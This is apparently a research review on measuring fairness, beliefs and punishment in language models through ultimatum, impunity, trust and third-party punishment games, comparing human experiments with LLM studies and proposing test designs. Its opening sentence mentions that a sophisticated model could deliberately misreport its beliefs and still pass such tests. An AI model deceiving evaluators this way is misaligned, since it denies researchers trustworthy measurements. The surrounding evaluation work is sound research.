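Passing both tests would show that a model behaves like some roughly rational agent with the stated belief, but would not prove that the model holds that belief. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

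#### Beliefs in a trust game

In diagnosis, unlike in bargaining, the patient's condition does not depend on how the patient judges the doctor's choice. Evidence from an economic game is less encouraging, though it comes from older and weaker models. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the trust game, in which one player sends some of $10 to another, the amount sent is tripled, and the other player decides how much to return.

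The researchers asked each model how a person's age, education and other traits would affect the amount that person sent. They had the model role-play 50 such people and compared the predicted order of the amounts sent with the order in the role-play. A correlation of 1 means the orders matched, and 0 means they were unrelated. When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation across traits was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and 0 for the smaller one. Explaining the rules of the game before asking for predictions did not reliably help.

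The researchers also put each model's own predictions into its prompt. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to 0 for Gemma. When the researchers supplied slightly altered predictions instead, all three models followed them poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.30.

In a further test, each model forecast how much it would send to a partner who always returned a fixed amount. The forecasts generally got worse the further ahead the model had to look. The test is relevant to bargaining research because it separates stating a plausible belief from using it. But the forecasts were about what a character would send, so they do not show how well a proposer's predictions about a responder would guide its offers.

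The word "belief" has other meanings in this literature. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses "prosocial beliefs" to mean prompts that give a model a greedy, fair or selfless persona. These prompts don't specify how likely a partner is to accept an offer.

### A protocol for language models

A test of an AI proposer should measure its beliefs and its offers in separate contexts. People who have just estimated the chance of rejection may make different offers, which is why Bellemare and colleagues asked for predictions only after the choice. But people may then adjust their predictions to justify what they did. Separate contexts avoid both problems because neither answer can influence the other. Both prompts should describe the responder in the same words, since the belief and the offer are comparable only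 if they concern the same partner.

The researcher should ask the model to estimate the chance of acceptance at every possible offer, including offers above half. The best response depends on how quickly acceptance rises with the offer, so an estimate for a single offer is not enough. Asking about acceptance half the time and rejection the other half would also help, given how much this wording affected people. With the full curve, the researcher can calculate the model's best response and how much less its actual offer would earn by its own estimates.

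Aher and colleagues measured acceptance curves for models simulating people in the responder's role. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) estimated how often GPT-4 accepted each amount over 20 trials. In a version with an extra turn, GPT-4 accepted less often as the offer became less fair, unlike in the classic game, where it had learned the rational responses. Such curves can be used to check a proposer's predictions about the responder, but they can't replace those predictions, because a model may not know how a copy of itself would respond.

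The most informative step is to tell the model what kind of responder it faces. Suppose it can offer any multiple of 10 out of 100, and compare three proposers. One is self-interested, another has Fehr-Schmidt weights of 0.6 on being ahead and 1 on being behind, and the last always splits evenly by rule:

| Known responder | Self-interested proposer offers | Inequality-averse proposer offers | Rule-following proposer offers |
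|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 10 or more | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts 30 or more | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts 60 or more | 60 | 60 | 50 |

The self-interested proposer offers the responder's threshold in every row. The last row, with the demanding responder, also distinguishes a proposer who dislikes inequality from one who follows a fixed rule, because only the rule-follower makes an offer that is certain to be rejected.

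Researchers can measure the strength of a preference by varying the probability instead. Suppose the proposer must offer either 30 or 50, the responder will certainly accept 50, and the prompt gives the chance *p* that the responder will accept 30. An offer of 30 has an expected utility of *p*(70 − 40*b*), so the proposer prefers it once *p* exceeds 50/(70 − 40*b*):

| Weight on being ahead (*b*) | Offers 30 if the chance of acceptance is above |
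|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 93% |
| 0.5 or more | never |

An agent that switches at 71% acts as if only its own payoff matters, while one that doesn't switch until 93% gives up money to avoid ending up far ahead of the responder. The responder's willingness to accept 30 is fixed before the offer, so researchers could also apply Yamin and colleagues' tests to these choices.

This works only if the model uses the information it receives. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) told Qwen 2.5 models how much other players contributed on average to a shared pot. For each extra token the others gave, the largest model (32 billion parameters) gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more, depending on the temperature, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave only 0.1 to 0.2 more. Over ten rounds, however, contributions generally stayed level or rose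 at every model size, whereas people's contributions fell. Teo concludes that the models did not update their beliefs during the game. Stating the responder's type in the prompt is therefore safer than expecting a model to infer it from earlier rounds.

When the researcher describes a responder that accepts every offer, the description should not change who receives the money. If the responder is a simple computer program, a fair agent may offer little because nobody benefits. It is better to describe a person who has already committed to accepting any offer, as responders can when they state their decisions in advance. The researcher can then ask the model, in another fresh context, how likely this person is to accept an offer of 10. If the model answers 100% but still offers 50, the risk of rejection is an unlikely explanation. If it answers 40%, it has not believed or understood the description,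 and the offer may still be strategic.

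## Turning down money: rejection of low offers

A responder already knows the offer, so unlike the proposer, it doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* points out that a generous offer has a straightforward strategic explanation, but a refusal doesn't unless the same players are likely to meet again. Refusals therefore look like strong evidence that the responder cares about something besides its own payoff.

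According to Güth and Kocher, people also refuse substantial amounts too often for mistakes to be the explanation. Mistakes could still explain why people refuse small offers more often than large ones, if people are more likely to make a mistake when it loses them less money.

Mistakes are harder to rule out for language models. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Meta's Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, which may reflect an extreme aversion to unequal splits or a failure to follow the game. A model also receives no real money, so it may lose nothing by refusing an offer.

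### Five motives for refusing

An inequality-averse responder refuses a low offer because it would rather both players get nothing than end up far behind. The weight *a* that it puts on being behind determines the lowest offer it will accept.

A responder who is angry at the proposer's intent is reacting to the proposer's choice as well as to the payoffs. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, treat rejection as a response to perceived unkindness, which depends on both the outcome and the intention behind it. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, assumes that people get angry at anyone who turns out to be less than minimally altruistic.

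A spiteful responder wants the proposer to have less, whether or not the proposer has been unfair. Other responders may refuse out of a bargaining habit. In repeated dealings, turning down a bad offer can lead to a better one, and people may keep doing it even when there will be no further offers. A language model may refuse because it imitates people.

These motives lead to different behavior when the circumstances of the offer change. Suppose a responder would normally refuse 20 of 100 units:

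| Motive | A random device picked the offer | The proposer had no other option | Refusing costs only the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Anger at intent | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, unless it refuses to express anger |
| Spite | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Bargaining habit | Probably accepts | May refuse | May refuse |
| Imitation of people | Refuses less often | Refuses less often | Refuses less often |

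Inequality aversion and spite produce the same answers here, so telling them apart takes another test. Suppose two players have 50 units each, and one can pay 1 unit to destroy 5 of the other's. An inequality-averse player won't pay, because the payoffs are already equal, but a spiteful player will if it values each unit the other loses at more than a fifth of a unit of its own.

### Who made the offer, and what else they could have done

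Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, asked people for the smallest share of $10 they would accept and varied where the division came from. On average, they demanded about $2.90 when the other player chose the division and about $1.20 when a random device did.

The payoffs were the same in both cases, so a responder who cared only about payoffs would have demanded the same amount in both. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a threshold of 29% implies a weight on being behind of about 0.7, and a threshold of 12% implies about 0.16. Most of the amount people demanded therefore seems to depend on whether another person made the choice. The remaining $1.20 could reflect inequality aversion or spite.

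A random device removes the human chooser entirely. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the human proposer and changed the alternatives instead. The proposer could always keep 8 points and offer 2, but the other available division varied:

| The proposer's other option (proposer/responder) | Responders who rejected the 8/2 offer |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
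| None (8/2 was the only division) | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

Responders refused an offer of 2 points about five times as often when the proposer could have split the points evenly as when the proposer's only other option was to give them nothing. Falk and colleagues conclude that theories based only on final payoffs cannot fully explain rejection. The proposer's intentions don't fully explain it either, because 18% of responders refused even when the proposer had no choice.

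### Refusals that cost only the responder

In the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses the offer. Refusing 20 of 100 units therefore leaves the responder with 0 instead of 20, while the proposer still gets 80. This widens the gap from 60 to 80 and does not punish the proposer, so neither inequality aversion nor spite can explain the refusal.

Experimental results differ on how often people refuse anyway. In Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick's 1995 experiment, responders accepted every unequal offer in the last five rounds. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) reports that 30% to 40% of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60% to 70% in the standard ultimatum game. The impunity game rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal. The researchers suggest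 that emotions such as anger commit people to behaving consistently, even when a particular refusal achieves nothing.

Yamagishi and colleagues attributed Bolton and Zwick's result to wording, because that experiment had not described the choice as accepting or rejecting. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) used those words and still found few refusals in the impunity game. Proposers chose between a 50:50 and an 80:20 split without knowing which game they were in, so unfair offers were about equally common in both. Responders refused 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game.

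The responders also reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game, where they refused less, so anger alone poorly explains most of these refusals. However, the participants played 48 rounds, which may have weakened an impulse that would show up in a single encounter. Buskens and colleagues also criticize the earlier study by Yamagishi and colleagues for controlling which offers responders saw, since some participants may have doubted that their decisions affected a real proposer.

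When responders could no longer hurt the proposer by refusing, refusals fell by about half in Yamagishi and colleagues' experiments and by about four fifths in Buskens and colleagues'. Some people do seem to refuse even when it has no effect on the proposer. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* also found private refusals well above zero, though public refusals were more common.

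### Spite and moral reasoning

People may also refuse low offers on moral principle. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested this idea with a mathematical model of a person who considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The model keeps the Fehr-Schmidt penalties but shifts some of the weight from the person's actual payoff to the payoff they would get in that imagined case.

Let *v* be the weight that remains on the actual payoff. A responder offered a share *s* below one half accepts if *vs* is at least *a*(1 − 2*s*), which gives

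*s* ≥ *a* / (*v* + 2*a*)

If *a* is zero, the responder accepts everything, however strong its moral concern. If *a* is 0.2, the threshold is 14% for a person with no moral concern (*v* = 1) and 22% for one who puts half the weight on the imagined payoff (*v* = 0.5). The money lost by refusing now counts for less, while being behind hurts as much as before. (This holds only while the threshold is below what the person would offer as a proposer. Above that, the person would be refusing their own offer.)

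Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that spite is necessary and sufficient for refusing positive offers. Morality, as they model it, amplifies spite but cannot cause a refusal by itself. They define spite as putting a negative weight on the other player's payoff, which in their model is equivalent to disliking being behind, so their result does not show that people who refuse want to do harm. Because the model has no term for intentions, it also cannot explain why people treated the same 8/2 offer differently in Falk and colleagues' experiment.

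### The thresholds that language models state

Araujo and Uhlig asked each of their six models for the lowest share it would accept. As with the offers, they varied the sum, whether the proposer was a person or another AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised a person.

| Model | Average threshold (% of the sum) | Change when a person proposes (points) | Change when advising a person (points) |
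|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | −14.9 | −9.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.5 | +6.5 | −11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3 | +12.8 | +29.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7 | +1.7* | −3.3 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

GPT-5 mini came very close to accepting any positive amount, whatever the sum, as self-interest predicts. Mistral 7B usually insisted on an even split. All six models demanded less on average than they offered as proposers.

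The averages again hide large changes. When Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI, its fitted acceptance threshold rose from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000. A self-interested responder would accept any positive share of either sum, and people have more reason to accept a small share when the sum is large. Llama 3.2 3B, playing for itself, demanded about 69% of $10 from a human proposer. Inequality aversion cannot explain that demand, because an inequality-averse responder always accepts half.

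Five of the six models set a lower threshold when advising a person than when deciding for themselves. They may have been less willing to give up a person's money to protest a low offer. But Araujo and Uhlig also worded the two questions differently, asking what the model "would" accept for itself and what the person "should" accept, and "should" may have prompted more textbook reasoning.

A high threshold may also mean that the model puts little value on the money. If Mistral 7B gave its own payoff full weight (*v* = 1), its average threshold of 47% would require a weight on being behind of about 7, far above the human average of 0.47. With *v* at about 0.03, a weight of 0.2 would be enough to produce the same threshold.

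### Thresholds and actual offers

Stating a threshold in advance is different from refusing an actual offer. A question about the "lowest" acceptable share may lead a model to answer with the theoretical minimum, and any numbers in the prompt can influence the answer. The prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* includes an example in which the responder accepts $40 of $100, which could serve as an anchor.

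Researchers can instead present one offer and ask for a decision. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses a prompt in which the proposer has already decided how many of 100 tokens to offer, and the model chooses "Accept" or "Reject". Finding a threshold this way takes many runs with different offers. The result may not match the threshold the same model outputs when asked for one directly, so researchers should measure both.

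*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models prompts meant to induce an emotion, then tested them on every whole-number offer below half of several sums. Most models rejected offers more often after sadness or disgust prompts than in a neutral condition, as people have done in earlier experiments. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from published descriptions of the human results.

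#### The Heidelberg study of personality prompts

In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) also used an actual offer. They had 17 open models play both roles in a €40 ultimatum game and collected more than 400,000 decisions. Proposers chose between an even split and keeping €32. Responders always faced the lower offer, €8. The comparison data came from 4,166 people.

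The prompts described personalities at five levels of the Dark Factor, a measure of how far someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. The lowest-level prompt described the model as prioritizing fairness and cooperation, while the highest described it as ruthlessly pursuing its own interests and willing to inflict harm.

Overall, the models accepted the €8 in 80.4% of cases and people in 81.0%, but this close match is misleading because the models varied widely. Five accepted every time, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 7B accepted only about 20% of the time. Since every responder saw the same offer, the study cannot show whether a model that often refused was reacting to unfairness or would also have refused an even split.

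Personality had a large effect on offers but a smaller one on refusals. The share of proposers who offered an even split fell from 91% at the least selfish level to 17% at the most selfish. The acceptance rate rose from 69% at the least selfish level to 92% at the middle level, then fell to 75% at the most selfish.

The fairest persona therefore refused most often. It may have done so to uphold an even split, while the most selfish persona may have refused out of hostility. They would then resemble two types of people that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified. Both types refuse low offers, but one gives a lot in the dictator game and the other gives nothing. However, Ferraz and colleagues' figures combine all 17 models, so the fairest persona's refusals could come from different models than the most selfish persona's.

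Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models failed to reproduce the human relationship between personality and refusal, but their paper describes that relationship inconsistently. People with higher Dark Factor scores accept the unfair offer much less often according to the results section, but more readily according to the discussion. The models' odds of accepting rose by about 20% for each standard deviation of the Dark Factor. The models therefore reversed the human pattern if the results section is right, or followed a weaker version of it if the discussion is right.

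### Separating the motives in AI agents

Chan and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a form of the impunity game, using stories in which the proposer kept its share even if the offer was refused. Larger instruction-tuned models tended to recommend refusing stingy offers more often. In a person, this would suggest anger or habit. But the study included no standard ultimatum game for comparison, so the models may not have taken into account that the proposer would lose nothing.

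Imitation of human text probably doesn't fully explain these refusals. Behavior changed little with size in the GPT-3 models without instruction tuning, so Chan and colleagues suggested that the tuning played a crucial role.

They also described some interactions as one-shot and others as endlessly repeated, but this difference had no significant effect on the models' choices. A responder who refuses low offers to get better ones later should refuse more often when the players will meet again. The result is consistent with a bargaining habit that doesn't depend on whether the players will meet again, but also with models that didn't use the description.

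Araujo and Uhlig's comparison of human and AI proposers partly resembles Blount's experiment. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game* reports that people reject offers less often when they believe they are playing against a computer. Three of Araujo and Uhlig's six models likewise required a smaller offer from an AI than from a person, but Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B required a larger one. Unlike a random device, however, an AI proposer still chooses its offer.

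None of these AI studies had a random device make the offer, varied the proposer's alternatives as Falk and colleagues did, or compared public with private refusals. These tests would be easy to run, since each changes only a sentence or two of the prompt, but the results would be harder to interpret because a model could reproduce the published human results by imitation. To check, researchers could tell the model that people refuse random offers more often than chosen ones, the reverse of what Blount found. A model that imitates people should then refuse more of the random offers, while one that objects to the proposer's intentions should still refuse more of the chosen ones.

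### Why a fair agent might accept everything

Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, an agent with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.6 does not mind having less than others but dislikes having more. It would accept an offer of 1 unit out of 100, but as a dictator it would give away 50.

An agent may accept a low offer out of generosity. If it values the proposer's payoff as much as its own, accepting 1 unit out of 100 is worth all 100 units to it, and refusing would leave both players with nothing.

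Several older models combined low thresholds with generous gifts. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had each model play the dictator game and state a threshold in the ultimatum game, 100 times each:

| Model | Average dictator gift (%) | Average threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 9.2 |
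| OpenAI o1 | 42.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6 | 21.9 |

GPT-4o would accept a tenth of the money, but it gave away almost exactly half and usually punished unfairness toward others. If we ranked the models' fairness by the smallest offer each would accept, DeepSeek-R1 would come first because it demanded the most, even though it gave away the least.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports a similar combination for Gemma, which accepted almost all positive offers but had an estimated weight of 0.54 on being ahead. That estimate comes from ultimatum offers, so it is weaker evidence than the dictator gifts.

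People's refusals are not a reliable sign of generosity either. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, found that extraordinarily altruistic adults refused unfair offers no more often than a comparison group. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, report that most participants in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji accepted even an offer of zero.

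An agent that accepts every offer can still be a poor negotiator, because proposers who learn of its policy can offer it almost nothing, and its user bears the loss. To find out whether such an agent is fair to others, researchers need to see what it gives when it controls the money.

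## Paying to punish unfairness between others

A responder who refuses a low offer may want revenge on the proposer. Third-party punishment removes this motive, because the divider has mistreated someone else and the observer gains nothing by paying to punish. An observer who pays anyway seems to care how other people are treated, which would be a form of intrinsic fairness.

*Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) tested this with 66 students in Zurich, who played once in anonymous groups of three. The dictator had 100 points and could give the recipient up to 50 of them, in steps of 10. The observer had 50 points to keep or spend on "deduction points", each of which took 3 points from the dictator. The points were worth real money. The instructions avoided words such as "punish". Observers stated in advance how much they would deduct for each possible gift.

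Roughly 60% of the observers punished dictators at each gift below half, although a self-interested observer would deduct nothing. Observers spent 14 points on average when the dictator gave nothing, which took 42 points from the dictator. Their spending fell by about 2.8 points for every 10 points given, and dictators who gave half lost almost nothing. A dictator who gave nothing could still expect to keep about 58 points, slightly more than one who gave half.

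Victims punish more than outsiders do, however. In another experiment with 92 people, Fehr and Fischbacher compared recipients who could punish their own dictator with recipients who could punish only a dictator from another group. For every 10 points by which a gift fell short of half, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment and outsiders about 2.1. Giving less than half therefore reduced the dictator's earnings when the victim could punish, but not when only an outsider could.

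### Other explanations for the punishment

The observers had 50 points, and a dictator who gave nothing had 100, so envy could have motivated them. The Fehr-Schmidt formula shows how. With three players, it averages the penalties for inequality over the other two. Each point that the observer spends narrows the dictator's lead by 2 and the observer's own lead over the recipient by 1, so the observer's utility changes by

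−1 + *a* + *b*/2

An observer punishes if this is positive, and stops once the dictator has no more than the observer. For example, an observer with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6 would spend 25 points on a dictator who gave nothing, leaving each with 25. If 60% of observers did this and the rest never punished, average spending would be 15 points, falling by 3 for every 10 points the dictator gave. These figures are very close to those Fehr and Fischbacher found, although the observers in this example need not care how the dictator treated the recipient.

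Other results suggest that envy is not the whole explanation. In a version with the prisoner's dilemma, 5 of 24 observers punished players who had both defected, even though the observer had 40 points and the players had 25 each. Later researchers varied the starting money of 323 observers in an online game. Observers who started with less than a selfish divider reported more envy than those who started with the same amount, but they did not punish significantly more. Observers who reported more anger did punish more.

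#### Punishing to look trustworthy

Punishing can also signal that the punisher is trustworthy. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016), Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues reported that people trusted punishers more than non-punishers, and that punishers did behave in a more trustworthy way. When observers could help the victim directly, they were less likely to punish, and punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness. Helping may improve an observer's reputation more than punishing does. In *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (2021), Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman found across 24 studies with 21,296 participants that people preferred to partner with observers who compensated victims. Even people inclined to punish had this preference.

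Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) suggest a different personal benefit, deterrence. Someone who mistreats a stranger may mistreat the observer next, so punishing that person can protect the observer.

Fehr and Fischbacher's observers were anonymous and played once, so they could not expect punishing to improve their reputation or how others treated them later. People may punish out of a habit that developed because it is useful in everyday life, but such a habit still counts as intrinsic if it continues when the agent expects no return.

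#### Experiments that invite punishment

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, argue that the standard design exaggerates people's willingness to punish. The only action observers can take is to punish, so any mistake they make counts as punishment. The other players see the result, which may make observers worry about how they look to others. Asking about a series of gifts suggests to observers that their answers should vary. Observers who decide in advance have to predict how angry they will be, and people often overestimate this. Questionnaires can also record envy as anger.

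They designed an experiment to avoid these problems. Each player started with $5, and a dictator took either $4 or nothing from a recipient. The participant was either the recipient or a witness. In the next round, the participant received another $5 and could give some of it to the former dictator, do nothing, or pay to remove some of the former dictator's money, at a cost of 25 cents per dollar. No third player was watching. (The dictator was really a computer program, and the researchers excluded participants who had become suspicious.)

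Only 11 of the 65 people who witnessed the unfair treatment paid to punish it, and the median amount was not significantly different from zero. Two of the 65 witnesses, compared with 13 of the 61 victims, removed at least $4, which was enough to cancel the dictator's gain. After the researchers accounted for envy, witnesses of unfair treatment were no angrier than witnesses of fair treatment.

The online game with 323 observers partly addresses these concerns. Observers who reacted to an actual decision punished about as much as those who decided in advance, so mistaken predictions of anger probably do not explain the usual results. However, the game offered no way to reward the divider. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Johan Almenberg and others in which observers could reward as well as punish. Observers still punished dividers who gave nothing, but only by a small amount on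 average.

#### Excuses not to punish

Kriss, Weber and Xiao (2016), in *Turning a blind eye, but not the other cheek*, examined whether people look for excuses to avoid paying to punish. Third parties said they preferred to punish, but avoided the opportunity when they could do so without revealing their preference. Victims sought out the opportunity to punish. Kriss and colleagues therefore call third parties reluctant punishers.

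This fits image concern better than a strong wish to see the divider punished. Still, a reluctant observer may care somewhat about fairness but also want to keep the money. The dispute continues, and *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) defends the view in its title. Overall, the human evidence indicates that some people will pay to punish unfairness between strangers, but when they have other options or a good excuse, fewer do so than the 60% in the original experiment.

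### Language models as observers

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, October 2025) compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 people over 796,100 decisions. The agents came from four models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Each model provided 1,017 agents, each with a persona prompt based on a real participant's age, gender and scores on five psychological tests, including one for sensitivity to injustice. The large number of agents therefore comes from varying the prompts given to only four models.

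In each round, the agent acted as an observer. It read that two players had earned 30 points together and that one of them had then divided the points. The splits ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favor. The observer had 10 points and could pay a stated cost, from 0 to 9 points, to reduce the divider's payoff to zero without changing the recipient's share. Combining six splits with ten costs gave 60 rounds, each with a new pair of players. The observer also rated numerically how positive and how intense its emotions were, once after seeing the split and again after deciding.

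People punished more often as the splits became less equal and less often as the cost rose. All four models punished more often than people. The odds that an agent would punish were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. (The odds ratio printed for DeepSeek-V3 is 8.4, but its regression coefficient implies a far larger difference.)

The models' punishment also jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high as the splits became more unequal. Envy explains this poorly. The observer always had less than the divider, but under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, each extra point the divider keeps makes punishment more attractive by the same amount, *a*/2, so punishment should rise gradually across the different costs. A rule to punish any split that favors the divider would produce the jump.

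However, the game had no mild punishment. Someone who accepted a 16:14 split may have disapproved of it but thought that losing all 16 points was too harsh. The models would impose that loss on a player who kept one point more than half.

#### Cost and reported emotion

To compare the influences on each group, Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict its choices from the unfairness of the split, the cost and the first emotion ratings. They then estimated how strongly each factor pushed the predictions toward punishment (positive numbers) or away from it (negative numbers):

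| | Reported emotion | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | +0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.08 | +0.14 |

Every group punished less as punishment became more expensive, except GPT-3.5, which punished more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more like people than the other two models did.

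The numbers in the table exaggerate some of the differences because they come from shares of a fixed total. When emotion has a larger share, cost has a smaller one, even if each extra point of cost deters the agent just as much. Some of the effect attributed to emotion ratings may also come from the split itself, because the two are closely related. But a separate analysis of the choices also found that the models generally responded less to cost than people did.

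The people were responsive even though very little money was at stake. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so even the most expensive punishment cost a participant only about one US cent.

Both people and models punished less when the researchers removed the questions about emotions. According to their statistical model, these questions roughly doubled the odds of punishment for people and o3-mini, and multiplied them by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5. The questions also made the models less sensitive to cost. People who solved a short math problem instead of rating their emotions did not punish more than before, so the interruption alone does not explain the effect on people.

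Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions, and that the experiment rules out patterns inherited from the training data as the explanation. The second conclusion is too strong. In human writing, people who say they are outraged often then punish someone. A model that has just rated its emotion as strongly negative may punish because that is the likely continuation of the text. The model may also take the question as a hint that the experimenter expects an emotional reaction. Either way, the high punishment rates partly reflect how the researchers posed the question.

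#### The study with a $30 division

A study with two of the same authors, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used a similar game and found that one model hardly punished at all. Over 60 rounds, 104 agents per model and 54 people judged divisions of $30 that gave the recipient between $10 and $15. As observers, they could accept the division and receive $10, or give up some of that money to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

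Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, rarely punished, and its choices changed little with unfairness or cost. This is close to what a self-interested observer would do, but a model whose choices didn't depend on the division at all could behave the same way. DeepSeek-V3 punished the most, and cost had little effect on its choices, as in *Outraged AI*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mostly punished unequal divisions and accepted equal ones. Llama-3-8B also punished often, but its choices depended less on whether the division was fair.

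The prompt may have encouraged these results. It calls the observer "the judge", states that giving exactly $15 may indicate a fair distribution, and adds that other divisions are "not absolutely fair". A model that punishes everything except $15 could be applying the standard in the prompt. The agents also had to rate their emotions before choosing, and in the sample answer showing the required format, the observer chose to punish. This wording encourages punishment much more strongly than Fehr and Fischbacher's neutral "deduction points", and language models are trained to follow instructions closely.

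Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models can enforce norms and respond to the degree of unfairness and the cost of punishing it. This conclusion fits the GPT models reasonably well, but not Qwen-2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.

### Why a model might ignore the cost

A model that punishes at almost any cost may put great weight on the fairness norm, or may put little weight on the points it gives up. Let *m* be the value that an agent places on punishing a particular split, *c* the cost in points and *v* the weight on its own points. The agent punishes if

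*m* > *vc*

An agent with *m* = 20 and *v* = 1 and an agent with *m* = 2 and *v* = 0.1 both punish at any cost below 20 points, because their choices depend only on the ratio of *m* to *v*. In a game with costs from 0 to 9, both always punish. Raising the maximum cost enough would show where they stop, but it would not distinguish between them.

Researchers can tell these agents apart by offering to sell them something unrelated to fairness. Suppose both agents value choosing the color of the other players' tokens at 1, and the price is 5 points. The agent with *v* = 1 refuses because those points are worth 5 to it, while the agent with *v* = 0.1 pays because they are worth only 0.5 to it. If a model pays for trivial things as readily as it pays to punish, its punishment is weak evidence that it cares about fairness.

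Neither study included this test, and the existing evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may apply a rule against unfairness more rigidly because they have no real stakes, which fits a low *v* and the broader doubts about whether payoffs matter to an AI agent. But the emotion questions made the models less sensitive to cost without changing what the points could buy, so the points must have had some influence beforehand. The questions may have raised *m* or drawn the models' attention away from the cost.

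Neither explanation fits GPT-3.5, which punished more when the price rose. Even an agent that cares strongly about fairness should not do that, and an agent that gives its points no weight should ignore the price. GPT-3.5 may have misinterpreted the cost, or it may have associated greater sacrifice with greater virtue.

### Controls that would help to decide

**Giving up resources the agent needs.** Researchers could give an observer ten web searches for an assignment and make it give up three of them to punish. They could then compare its decisions with those of an observer that gives up points it can't use. If the first observer punishes much less, that would suggest that the points mattered little to the second. If it punishes about as much, it may care a great deal about the norm, or it may not have noticed that it needs the searches. Asking the agent in a separate context how losing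 the searches would affect its work would help show which explanation is right.

**Unfair splits made by chance.** A random device could produce the 16:14 split, as in Blount's experiment with responders. An observer that follows a rule about unequal numbers should punish as before, but one that objects to unfair behavior should not. *Intentionality matters for third-party punishment but not compensation in trust games* (Bicchieri and Maras, 2022) suggests that intentions matter more to people when they punish than when they help.

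**An option to compensate the recipient.** In both language-model studies, punishment destroyed the divider's payoff and gave the recipient nothing, so an observer that cared mainly about the recipient could not show it. Researchers could let the observer spend 3 points either to take 9 from the divider or to give 9 to the recipient. The observer should also be able to do nothing or to reward the divider, so that the choices do not imply that the divider deserves punishment.

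*Punish the Perpetrator or Compensate the Victim?* compares these two responses when pairs of people share a gain and when they share a loss. In the punishment part, 48 students in Shanghai observed how one member of each pair had divided 100 units that the two had earned or lost together. An AI version could also use losses. Most published games divide gains, so a model is less likely to have learned a ready answer for losses.

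A model that compensates instead of punishing may care about the recipient, but it may also have learned that helping looks better. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that people prefer those who compensate to those who punish. Varying whether anyone will learn of the choice would help separate these explanations, although the experimenter always sees the model's answer.

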